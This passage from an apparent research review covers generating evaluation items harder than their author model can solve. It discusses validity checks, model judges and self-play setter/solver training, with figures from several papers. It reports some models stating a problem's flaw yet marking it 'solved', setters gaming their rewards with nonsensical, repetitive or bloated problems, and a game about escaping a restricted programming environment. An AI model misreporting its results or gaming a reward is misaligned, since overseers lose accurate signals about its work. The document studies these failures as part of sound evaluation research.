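The unsolved pile also includes items that solvers can do but happened to miss. Suppose that 320 of the 1,000 items have a true pass rate of 50% and that each item gets four attempts. The chance of four failures in a row is 1 in 16, so about 20 of these items end up in the pile, bringing it to 118. The pass rate calculated from those same four attempts will be 0% for all 20.

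Fresh attempts fix this. After four more, the model will have solved about 19 of the 20 unlucky items at least once, and those can be removed from the pile. Ansari and colleagues likewise used one set of runs to choose questions for the audit and another to score the models.

But the faulty items remain, so their share of the pile rises from 51% to about 60% as the items missed by bad luck are removed. Failing an item again on fresh attempts shows that the first failure wasn't a fluke, but models fail faulty items more consistently than any other kind. When Guo gave the classifiers eight new crops of each photo they had all got wrong, they produced the stored label only 0.7% of the time, and most of those labels were wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers that when a frontier model scores 0% over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

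An experimenter therefore needs to check whether items are valid and test how hard they are. Checking validity first avoids wasting attempts on broken items. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and they scored 22%. On the 444 photos that showed only the labelled object according to two separate relabellings, the same models scored 44%. So the valid photos were hard, but much less hard than the unchecked set.

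### Which checks can keep an unsolved item

The table lists the common checks, roughly from strongest to weakest. The last column matters most when the goal is for a model to write items harder than it can solve.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss | Can it accept an item that no solver can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or symbolic proof | The answer follows from the formal statement | A formal statement that differs from the wording | Yes |
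| Slow brute-force program | The stored answers are right on small cases | Errors on large cases, or a misreading that both programs share | Yes |
| Running the reference answer | At least one reply passes the checker | A checker that doesn't match the statement | Yes |
| Agreement among solvers | Independent attempts reach the stored answer | Mistakes that the solvers share | No |
| A model as judge | The model noticed no fault | Faults the model overlooks | Yes |

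With a formal proof, the main remaining risk is that the theorem is stated wrongly. Epoch AI faced this risk with a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had AI translate 18 of them into Lean, a proof assistant, and warned that the translations might contain errors. Its proof checker can resist attempts to cheat, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant.

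Checking a formula properly also means testing whether it equals the stored answer, even if it is written differently. The physics benchmark PHYBench scores a reply by how many edits would turn it into the stored expression. Ansari and colleagues found that it gave zero to P/(3√6) because the stored answer was written as √6·P/18, which is equal. On another benchmark with a rule-based grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 13.0% to 94.6% after the physicists fixed the grading and dropped 26 of the 100 questions.

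*BenchEvolver* and *AutoCode* both use a brute-force comparison, which works because a slow program and a clever one rarely make the same mistake. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, used a similar method for mechanics problems, solving each one with two numerical methods and requiring the answers to agree to one part in a million. But both methods started from the same equations, so agreement couldn't expose a wrong choice of equations. A third program, written by others, covered three of the five families of harder problems.

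Running the reference answer is easy and catches many careless mistakes, but it is a much weaker check than it seems, because a pass shows only that someone who knows what the tests check for can satisfy them. Every task in SWE-bench Verified comes with a human-written fix and the tests that accompanied it, and the audit still found dozens of flawed tasks.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, of the newer SWE-bench Pro. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes through, while the figure from the review led by AI agents was 4.1%. Such faults make an item look easier than it is, so an evaluator who inspects only unsolved items won't find them.

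### Why agreement throws away the hardest items

Many pipelines accept an item only if several solvers, working from the statement alone, reach the stored answer. These pipelines can't distinguish an item that is too hard for every solver from one with a wrong stored answer, because in both cases the solvers' answers differ from the stored one, so they discard both. *MindLoom*, which drops a problem after three failed attempts, has this limit.

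The rule also removes items that solvers can do only occasionally, so a stricter rule leaves easier items. If the rule requires at least five correct answers out of eight, it keeps an item with a true pass rate of 80% 94% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 20% about 1% of the time.

Statistical methods that flag suspicious items by looking at which solvers pass them have a related weakness, because an item that every solver fails gives them no pattern to examine. They look for patterns such as weak models passing an item that strong ones fail. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the items flagged by such a method were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

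Disagreement is more useful as a reason to recheck an item. When models' answers conflicted with a contributor's, Son and colleagues sent the problem back to the contributor, which led to 87 corrections. A model that wrote an item could similarly recheck its construction notes, which the solvers never saw. If a program generated the item, the author can also use the program to generate smaller versions that solvers can do. If the solvers and the program agree on two hundred small versions, a mistake in the program is much less likely, though this doesn't prove that the large version is right.

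### Models as judges of flawed problems

A judge doesn't always have to solve a problem to see that it is flawed, so in principle a model can vet items it can't solve. Son and colleagues tested part of this skill with 99 problems they had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a single answer. A model got credit only if it pointed out the flaw. The best model, GLM-5, averaged 49.5%, while the best closed model scored 43.1% and Qwen3-235B scored 2.7%.

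More computation didn't reliably raise success rates. With more reasoning and a longer token limit, the share of problems GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once in three tries rose from 18.5% to 29.7% on the main set but fell from 60.6% to 55.6% on the flawed problems.

The models in that test are about a year old, and newer ones do better on the mechanics problems. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of problems, each consisting of a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, but the model had to finish by reporting "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible versions. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 out of 90.

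In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved" anyway. In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Fable 5.1 noted the inconsistency, ignored the gauge and marked the problem as solved. A person reading the reply would know the item was faulty, but a pipeline that checks only the final status would keep it.

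The wording of that status made a large difference. Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved only 19 of the valid ones, down from 24. Opus 5 also rejected all 30, and solved no fewer of the valid problems. With the original wording, it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs, then only 12 about a day later with the same prompts, so anyone using a model as a judge should measure its error rate again before each large batch.

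High scores on the mechanics problems probably overstate how well a model would vet its own hardest items. Yang and Wang planted each flaw so that it contradicted something a solver could calculate, and a model that works through the beam problem will run into the contradiction. The rejected problems in *SOOHAK* contain mistakes that their writers had missed. If a flaw shows up only near the end of a long solution, a model that can't get that far won't find it.

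Model judges also miss faults that people can see. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. On photos selected because classifiers got them wrong, the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they flagged were wrong. If judges of text items did equally well on the pile of 98, removing the items they flagged would leave about 19 faulty items and 31 valid ones, and the faulty share would fall from 61% to 38%. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from such photos, the pair caught only 40% of the wrong labels, and 76% of the labels they flagged were wrong. At those rates, 55% of the remaining items would be faulty.

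## Self-play between a problem setter and a solver

Backward construction and chaining follow recipes worked out in advance, whereas in *self-play* the model that writes the problems learns by trial and error which ones a solver finds hard. Researchers call this model a setter, proposer, challenger or conjecturer. The setter and the solver usually start as copies of one model, so a setter that learns to write valid items the other copy can't solve comes close to writing items harder than it can solve itself. Whether it learns this depends mostly on what its training rewards.

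### The training loop

Both the setter and the solver train by reinforcement learning. A typical round goes like this:

1. The setter writes a batch of problems.
2. The solver attempts each problem several times, seeing only the statement.
3. A checker, or a vote among the solver's answers, decides which attempts count as correct.
4. The setter gets a reward based on how often the solver succeeded, and trains on it.
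5. The solver trains on the new problems, with a reward for each correct answer.

The next round starts with the improved setter and solver. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes *R-Zero*-style training in which the setter trains for five steps and then the solver trains for ten. The solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever it gets a new batch of questions.

If the setter's reward is simply the solver's failure rate, the setter can maximize it by writing nonsense. The systems below prevent this in different ways, and two of them also give the setter no reward for a valid problem that the solver never solves.

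### Absolute Zero: letting Python supply the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of them from the other two. When the puzzle is to predict the output, the setter writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the correct answer, so the setter doesn't have to work out the output itself.

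This is a real gap between writing and solving, but much of it comes from access to Python. A solver that could run the program would get the output immediately, so these puzzles fail the equal-tools rule for a cold solve. Puzzles that give the output and ask for an input are more promising, because running the program only checks a guess and the solver still has to come up with one.

If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

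- 0, if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1;
- 1 − *s*, otherwise.

The setter gets a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and nothing for one it never gets right. The reasoning is that a solver can't learn from a puzzle on which every attempt gets the same score.

The setter can't see the solver's true pass rate *p*, and its reward is based on a small sample of attempts. Over *n* attempts, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 8, this peaks at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. At a pass rate of 2%, it is 0.13. With more attempts, the reward would peak at a lower pass rate (about 4.5% for a hundred attempts), but a puzzle the solver can never solve gets no reward however many attempts there are.

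Training only on programming puzzles they wrote themselves raised two 7-billion-parameter models' average scores on mathematics tests by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

### R-Zero: letting the solver vote

Most mathematics problems don't come with a program that produces the answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore had the solver answer each question ten times and used its most common answer as the reference. The prompt also asks the setter for an answer, but as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out, the reward uses the solver's most common answer instead.

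If *q* is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the setter's reward is

1 − 2|*q* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. Five matching answers earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn 0. After training the setter, the system has it write 8,000 questions and keeps those with three to seven matching answers.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a result about how much a solver can still learn. For a problem with pass rate *p*, the distance between the current solver and an ideal one is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²), where β is a training setting. This lower bound is largest at *p* = ½. For a problem the solver never solves, the bound is zero, but the distance to an ideal solver may be enormous. The argument supports 50% as a good place to get a training signal, but it doesn't show that a solver has less to learn from harder problems.

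The stored answers got worse as training went on. The table shows how often they matched the answers of two outside models, along with the 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on mathematics tests.

| Round | Stored answers matching GPT-4o | Stored answers matching Gemini | Solver's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
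| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes, and they differ by up to 14 points here, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but the decline is clear on either measure.

The questions also got harder. The solver from round 1 matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of that round's questions but only 47% of those from round 3. Some of this drop may reflect faulty questions, since *Questioning the Questions* found that few were valid by the fifth round.

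Wrong answers only partly explain why the solver eventually got worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after round 1, when 70.6% of its stored answers were still correct, as graded by Gemini. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until that figure fell to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes its output less varied.

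They also had one model play both roles. Only 63.4% of its stored answers were correct in round 1 and 32.6% in round 3, and its test score peaked in round 1. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote. If so, a model's confidence in its reference answer to its own problem is a poor reason to trust that answer.

### Why a 50% target stops at the edge of ability

A problem that the solver gets right half the time is one it can solve. When the solver improves, the same problem earns the setter less reward, so the setter has to write something harder. The problems can therefore get harder for many rounds without becoming too hard for the solver.

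The vote makes this limit stricter. Suppose the setter writes a valid problem and all ten of the solver's answers are wrong. If they mostly differ, the most common one might appear twice, which gives a reward of 0.4, and the filter discards the problem. If five of them agree, the reward is 1, and the problem goes into the training set with the wrong answer. Training then rewards the solver for repeating its mistake. Either way, the system doesn't get a hard problem with its correct answer.

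The vote share measures how much the solver agrees with itself, which is why *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a later system with the same reward formula, describes the target as 50% self-consistency. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This gives the setter more information about where the solvers are unsure, but the label is still their most common answer, so if they all get a problem wrong, its label can't be correct.

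### VHG: paying for problems the solver never solves

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, present a system called VHG that removes this limit. The setter has to supply a reference answer along with the problem, and a checker examines the pair before the solver's failures count for anything. The reward is

*V* × (1 − *A*),

where *V* is 1 if the checker accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and *A* is the solver's accuracy.

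Here is what the three systems would pay for a valid problem, before any penalty for repetition, if the solver attempted it ten times.

| Correct attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | VHG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1, depending on how many wrong answers agree | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1, depending on how many wrong answers agree | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero and VHG differ only in the top row. Absolute Zero could also have rewarded the setter for unsolved puzzles, at least where Python had supplied the answer, but its purpose is to train the solver, which learns nothing from an unsolved puzzle.

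The main experiment uses integrals, which the setter makes backward by differentiation. The integral worked through earlier, with the answer −sin(ln *x*)/*x*, is one of VHG's, and the setter made it from the function −1/*x*. In another case it started from *x* − arctan *x* and divided by 1 + *x*². The quotient rule gives the derivative

(−*x*² + 2*x* arctan *x*)/(1 + *x*²)²,

which became the problem. SymPy checks each pair by differentiating the answer. Neither the setter nor the solver uses SymPy, so they compete on equal terms.

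The setter learned backward construction before self-play, when the researchers trained it on examples written by another model, deepseek-chat. They had told deepseek-chat to differentiate a known function and disguise where the result came from. Self-play then taught the setter to do the calculus correctly and to choose functions that make hard problems.

The first-round figures show that it learned these in that order. The last column is the average reward, calculated from the other two.

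| Training step | Share of outputs that are valid | Solver's pass rate on valid outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

At the start, about 70% of the setter's outputs received no reward because they were invalid, so the setter could increase its reward fastest by fixing its mistakes. The valid problems became slightly easier during this phase. Once most outputs were valid, the setter could gain more reward by writing harder problems, and the solver's pass rate fell from 42.0% to 17.6% over 150 steps. In the same period, the share of outputs that were valid and solved at most 30% of the time rose from 27.5% to 58.5%.

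The most relevant figure is the share of outputs that were valid but that the solver never solved, which rose from 4.6% in the first round of self-play to 7.0% in the second and 8.7% in the third. SymPy had checked the answers, so wrong reference answers can't explain these failures, as they can for unsolved items on many other tests.

The solver had only ten attempts at each problem, though, and ten failures rule out only pass rates above about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The solver would solve some of these integrals in a second set of attempts, but Lai and colleagues don't report one for each round's unsolved problems. The solver and setter also started as the same model but were trained differently, so this is close to a cold solve but not identical to one.

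### Comparing VHG with R-Zero

Lai and colleagues also tested whether the problems make better training material. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter solver got an integral right on one attempt after different kinds of training. The competition and qualifier problems come from AntiderivBench, which is based on an integration contest at MIT. The researchers collected the third set from textbooks and websites.

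| Training | Competition (66 problems) | Qualifier (177) | Third set (532) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-play | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| The same, with the example data added | 42.9% | 66.6% | 57.4% |
| R-Zero, best round overall | 30.7% | 62.8% | 52.9% |
| VHG, round 3 | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

VHG beats R-Zero by 12 to 20 points, but the checker doesn't account for the whole gap. R-Zero starts with no problems, while VHG has textbook integrals to start from, examples from deepseek-chat, and other collected problems mixed into the solver's training. Lai and colleagues say they compare complete systems and that a fully matched comparison isn't possible. Reinforcement learning without self-play is a fairer baseline, and VHG beats the better of that baseline's two versions by about 8 points on each test.

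For general mathematics, where SymPy can't check most answers, VHG uses GPT-5.4 as the checker. VHG's advantage was much smaller here than on integrals. The solver's overall score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, compared with 66.2% for the best round of R-Zero and 67.6% for reinforcement learning without self-play.

This version is also weaker evidence that a model can write problems it can't solve. GPT-5.4 is far stronger than the model whose work it checked, and it accepted only 44.9% of the 46,080 problems. The main training set contains only problems that the solver got right in 10% to 90% of attempts, so it excludes any that the solver never solved.

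### What makes the problems hard for larger models

If a problem is hard only because of a quirk of the solver the setter trained against, a different model should find it easy. To test this, Lai and colleagues gave the hardest problems to three larger models from the same Qwen3 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The problems included 1,000 valid integrals that the 4-billion-parameter solver had never solved and 100 general mathematics problems chosen from 2,129 hard candidates. The researchers report that the problems remained challenging for all three models.

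So a small setter can write problems that are hard for a model eight times its size. This is encouraging for an evaluator who wants to test a successor model, although "challenging" problems can still be solvable, and models from the same family may well share weaknesses.

The problems themselves look less impressive than this result. One of the integrals that the paper prints as an example starts from the function *S* = 3*e*ᵗ(*t*² − 2*t* + 2), where *t* is the cube root of *x*. The derivative of *S* is simply *e*ᵗ. The setter multiplied *S* by ln *x*, so by the product rule the new problem should be to integrate

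*e*ᵗ ln *x* + *S*/*x*.

But the setter never simplified the derivative of *S*. It wrote *e*ᵗ ln *x* as two long terms full of fractional powers, most of which cancel. The other printed integral has the same flaw. A solver has to simplify the expression before it can see the structure, and this extra work probably accounts for a good part of the difficulty.

One of the general mathematics examples is easier still. The original problem asks for the volume of the solid formed by all vectors **v** with **v**·**v** = **v**·**c**, for a given **c**. The solid is a ball whose diameter is the length of **c**. In the new version, the right-hand side is **v**·**a** + **v**·**b** + **v**·**c**, so the solver only has to add the three vectors and proceed as before. The small model failed this every time, but a current frontier model would solve it easily, so a model can write an item that it can't solve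 but that is still useless for testing much stronger models.

The valid integrals also grew longer, from an average of 24 numbers, variables and operations in the first round to 31 in the second and 44 in the third. The depth of nesting increased much less, from 6.2 levels to 7.2. This is consistent with the setter making problems harder mainly by adding terms, although a longer integral can also require more thought.

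### Repetitive problems

A checker keeps the setter from being rewarded for invalid problems, but the setter can still write the same valid problem repeatedly. Once it finds a kind of problem that gets a high reward, training encourages it to write more of that kind.

R-Zero's penalty groups questions that share much of their wording and deducts the group's share of the batch from each question's reward. If a quarter of the batch is nearly the same question, each copy loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the solver's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty compares only wording, though, so it is easy to evade. The same problem written once about apples and once about oranges might count as two different questions.

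VHG's reward has no such penalty. Instead, the researchers give the setter a variety of starting functions and remove duplicates afterwards. In a test at the end of the first round, the setter produced 249 valid integrals, but only 102 distinct ones. Some repetition was expected because the test used each starting function ten times, but the 75.5% valid share in the table above still counts many problems more than once. Of 204,800 training outputs analysed, only 9,077 were valid problems that the setter hadn't written before.

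Duplicate problems mostly just waste an evaluator's resources, since they are easy to delete, but a lack of variety is harder to fix. If a setter uses only three ways to disguise an integral, a test with a thousand of its problems may only measure whether a solver can recognize those three.

### Needlessly complicated problems

A setter can also drift towards problems that are valid and varied but ugly. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this in formal mathematics, where the proof assistant Lean checks every proof. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the setter wrote a related but simpler one for it to practise on.

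The setter's reward is zero if the solver never proves the practice theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise the reward is 1 − *s*, as in *Absolute Zero*, multiplied by a score from the Guide, a third copy of the model. The score is based on whether the practice theorem is relevant to the original and clearly stated.

After the researchers removed the Guide, more than 80% of the setter's theorems ended up with conclusions made of many statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Judging by pass rates alone, the setter was producing far more theorems that the solver could learn from, but the solver proved fewer of the original theorems. Problems could therefore have pass rates in the desired range and computer-verified proofs without being worth solving.

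With the Guide, the theorems kept a normal length and form, but the effect on the solver was modest. Extrapolating from the training runs, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the original theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The Guide also depended on human taste, since the researchers read theorems from a long trial run and told the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with the flaws they found.

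Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in code repair, where the setter drifted towards unrealistic bugs, and they addressed it by mixing in real ones. Both remedies tie the setter to something outside self-play. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and also stopped showing the setter the unproved theorems, it still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

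Leaving the setter untrained, which keeps it from learning bad habits, worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the same experiments but worse than training the setter, even without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed setter could write and ran out of useful practice.

The solver can also stop self-play from working. With one common training method, it became so consistent that it proved each theorem either every time or never. The setter gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. VHG would still have rewarded the setter for theorems the solver never proved, but only if the setter had supplied proofs, and the setter in this system writes only statements. Lean can confirm a proof that the solver finds, but when the solver finds none, nobody knows whether the theorem is too hard or false.

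The practice theorems nevertheless helped the solver improve well beyond its initial ability. Self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 original theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though it used up to twice as much computation. After 200 rounds, the small model had also proved more of the full set than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same series did in four attempts per theorem. This comparison favors the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem.

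## How often models fail valid items they wrote themselves

A model can fail its own item in two ways. It can store a wrong answer when it writes the item, or it can store the right answer and then fail to reach it when solving the item cold. Only the second kind of failure shows that the model wrote a valid item it couldn't solve. Published figures don't always separate the two. The 4.2% in *AutoCode* measures how often the stored answer was wrong, though it can easily be read as the share of valid items the model couldn't solve.

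### The 4.2% from AutoCode

Zhou and colleagues started each new problem from an existing one on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. A language model added, removed or changed some of the conditions, then wrote a fast program as the reference answer and a slow brute-force program to check it. The system kept the problem only if the two programs agreed on every test that the slow one finished in time.

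This check raised the share of correct reference answers from 86% to 94%, but it threw out 27% of the problems. Out of every 100 problems, it must have removed about 10 of the 14 with wrong answers. It must also have removed about 17 with correct answers, perhaps because the model had made a mistake in the brute-force program.

Expert competitive programmers then graded the problems. They rated 61.6% good enough for training language models and 3.2% good enough for the top international contests. The new problems were on average 334 points harder than their seeds on the Codeforces rating scale, so someone with an even chance of solving the seed would have about a 13% chance of solving the new problem. OpenAI's o3 couldn't have replaced the experts, since its quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with theirs.

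Zhou and colleagues report that about 4.2% of the problems were solvable but beyond the model that wrote them. Their discussion of limitations explains that this means the model's reference program was incorrect, and they describe no cold solves. These are sound problems with wrong answers attached, which the comparison with the brute-force program is meant to discard. A wrong reference program is only one failed attempt, so the model might have solved some of these problems on a second try.

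The example in the paper's appendix is weaker still. Two restaurant chains want to build at the junctions of a road network with no loops. Neighbouring junctions can't have restaurants from different chains, and junctions two roads apart can't have restaurants from the same chain. Each chain must build at least one restaurant. The solver must find the largest possible total and list every way of dividing it between the chains.

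The problem statement includes a worked sample with five junctions in a row and gives the maximum as three restaurants. But one chain can build at junctions 1 and 2 and the other at junctions 4 and 5, for a total of four without breaking any rule. The model got wrong a case that is easy to check by hand, and a solver that relies on the sample will go wrong too. As printed, the item isn't valid, so it can't show that a model wrote a valid item it couldn't solve.

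### How an author can lose an answer it had

A model can store a correct program with an item and then fail to write one in a fresh session. With backward construction, this happens because the model started from the answer when it wrote the item, but doesn't have that answer when it tries to solve the item later.

But a model can also fail its own item by chance. If it can solve a problem half the time, it may get it right while writing it and wrong in the cold solve. The 5% or so of *AutoCode* problems with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.5 would behave roughly like this.

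A model may also get help when writing an item that it doesn't get when solving it, such as the rounds of repair in *BenchEvolver*. Any mixture of these causes could explain Gemini-3.1-Pro's 56.8% pass rate on its own hard items in that paper. New attempts to solve the items from scratch would help separate the causes, since a missing starting point, unlike bad luck, may keep causing failures.

### Cold solves in The Token Games

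*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) has the largest direct count, taken from duels among 18 models. In each round, one model writes a puzzle, which is a short Python function that returns true or false, and supplies an input that makes it return true. The opponent sees only the function and has to find any input that works. The prompts include no way for either model to run code.

This format avoids most of the validity problems of other tests. The function is both the puzzle's statement and its checker, so the two can't disagree. The game first runs the author's own answer through the function, and the author loses the round if that answer fails. Every puzzle that reaches the opponent therefore has at least one correct answer. A puzzle may still be easier than its author intended. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one that was supposed to require a long calculation with remainders, and GPT-5.5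 noticed that the number 1 satisfied it.

The 918 duels produced 12,852 puzzles. Opponents solved 55.6% of them and failed to solve 16.3%. The models that wrote the puzzles lost the other 28.2% because their own answers were wrong. Afterwards, Henniger and Poesia gave each model one attempt at each of its own valid puzzles, without its notes. The models solved 90.0% of them.

The table shows seven of the authors. The last three columns are shares of the author's valid puzzles.

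| Author | Own answer wrong | Valid puzzles | Opponent failed | Author failed cold | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2% | 670 | 64.3% | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 645 | 42.3% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5% | 639 | 37.7% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 688 | 29.8% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.4% | 540 | 24.6% | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.2% | 327 | 15.0% | 22.6% | 7.3% |
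| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.2% | 691 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| All 18 models | 28.2% | 9,231 | 22.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Models failed about one in ten of their own valid puzzles, but a model that solves each puzzle nine times out of ten would have the same failure rate.

Models failed their own puzzles more often when their opponents had failed them too. GPT-5.4 failed 16 of the 239 puzzles that its opponents had solved (7%) and 99 of the 431 that they had failed (23%). The other models, taken together, show much the same pattern. The author and the opponent worked separately, so their tendency to fail the same puzzles means that some puzzles must be harder than others.

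In 456 cases, 3.5% of everything the models wrote, the author failed its own puzzle cold and the opponent had solved it. These cases are the clearest evidence in the tournament that a model can write a valid item that it fails and another model solves. But some of these items were too hard for their authors on one attempt without being hard for other models. GPT-4o failed 18 of its 180 valid puzzles, and its opponents had solved all 18. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed its own valid puzzles more often than its opponents did.

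The 5% of valid puzzles that neither side solved are more interesting for an evaluator than the 95% that somebody solved, because two models failed them even though each has a checked answer. That checked answer already guarantees that a puzzle is solvable, which Henniger and Poesia use the 95% to support. GPT-5.4 wrote about a fifth of the unsolved puzzles. It is unknown how many would stay unsolved after more attempts, and some failures have nothing to do with difficulty. In one duel, Claude Opus 4.8 found exactly the answer that the puzzle's author had in mind, but the game counted it as wrong because it was wrapped in formatting marks.

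In the cold solve, authors also correctly answered 77% of the puzzles that had stumped their opponents. Stumping an opponent is usually a sign that the author is stronger or knows something the opponent doesn't, so counting stumped opponents would greatly overstate how often models write items they can't solve themselves.

### Wrong answers to sound puzzles

Some of the 28.2% of puzzles with wrong answers are good puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one that asks for whole numbers *u* and *v* with *u*² − 61*v*² = 1, where *v* must be larger than 10¹⁷. The smallest positive solution is *u* = 1,766,319,049 and *v* = 226,153,980. A standard formula gives the next solution by replacing *u* with 2*u*² − 1 and *v* with 2*uv*, and that solution is large enough. Gemini used the right method but made a mistake in the multiplication, and its value for *u* is wrong from the sixth digit on. It lost the round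 before its opponent, GPT-5.5, could try the puzzle.

More careful work prevents many of these mistakes. GPT-5.5 stored a wrong answer 66.4% of the time at a low reasoning setting and 9.7% at its highest. Checking the Gemini puzzle with a code tool would have revealed the error at once.

Without a tool, a model has to find its own mistakes, and it is probably worst at this on the items it can't solve, which most need checking. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) had models look for the first wrong step in worked solutions to mathematics problems. On a set of competition problems, GPT-5 found it 70.5% of the time when it could solve the problem itself, but only 24.6% of the time when it couldn't. The evidence is indirect because the solutions weren't GPT-5's own, but it suggests that rereading is a poor way for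 a model to catch mistakes in items near the limit of its ability.

*ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025), an older game, has a stricter rule. The software picks a random number up to 1,000, and a model writes a mathematics question with that answer. The software then hides the number and makes the same model answer the question. The opponent gets the question only if the model answers correctly. This prevents wrong answers, but it also excludes valid questions that the model can write but not solve.

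Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a question whose answer was 439, asking for the smallest prime above 400 that is one more than a multiple of 6 and five more than a multiple of 7. It then solved its own question, while Llama 3.1 405B failed in several tries. But opponents answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of games.

Under this rule, a model that writes a valid item and then fails it in a fresh attempt loses the game. In a second game, about escaping from a restricted programming environment, models solved their own challenges less than 2% of the time. Nobody had answers to these challenges beforehand, and they may have been impossible, so the failures can't be counted as failures on valid items.

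### Hashes, ciphers and remembered constants

The strongest puzzle writers in *The Token Games* relied heavily on cryptography. About 48% of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, which scrambles an input into a short code, and about 51% of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography of some kind. Henniger and Poesia gave all the valid puzzles to three other solvers, which solved 45% of those tagged as cryptography and 94% of those about manipulating digits. This gap is expected, because cryptographic functions are designed to be hard to reverse.

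A model without a code tool can't easily write such a puzzle, because it needs the hash of its secret input, and a standard hash function takes thousands of operations to compute. It can invent a simpler function and work through it step by step, or recall a published example.

At least twice, GPT-5.5 based a puzzle on public data that the solving model recognised. One puzzle hid a 24-letter password in the exponents of prime numbers, with the letters shifted along the alphabet. The code that the password had to match came from a public document for testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 undid each layer and recognised the example. Another puzzle gave the data of the first Bitcoin block and asked for the missing number. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the number instead of searching through about four billion candidates.

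Such puzzles partly test whether the solver has memorised the same documents as the author, and a fresh session of the same model has. That may be why GPT-5.5 solved 96% of its own valid puzzles even though its opponents failed to solve 42% of them.

A code tool would prevent some of these failures and make others possible. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a miniature encryption puzzle with a modulus of 1,022,117 and got its own answer wrong. With code, it could have tried every possible input in about a second, and so could any solver. But a model with code could also hash a long random string to create an item that no solver, itself included, could answer, as with the factoring items described earlier. The 10% failure rate comes from models reasoning without tools, so an evaluator shouldn't expect the same rate from models that have them.

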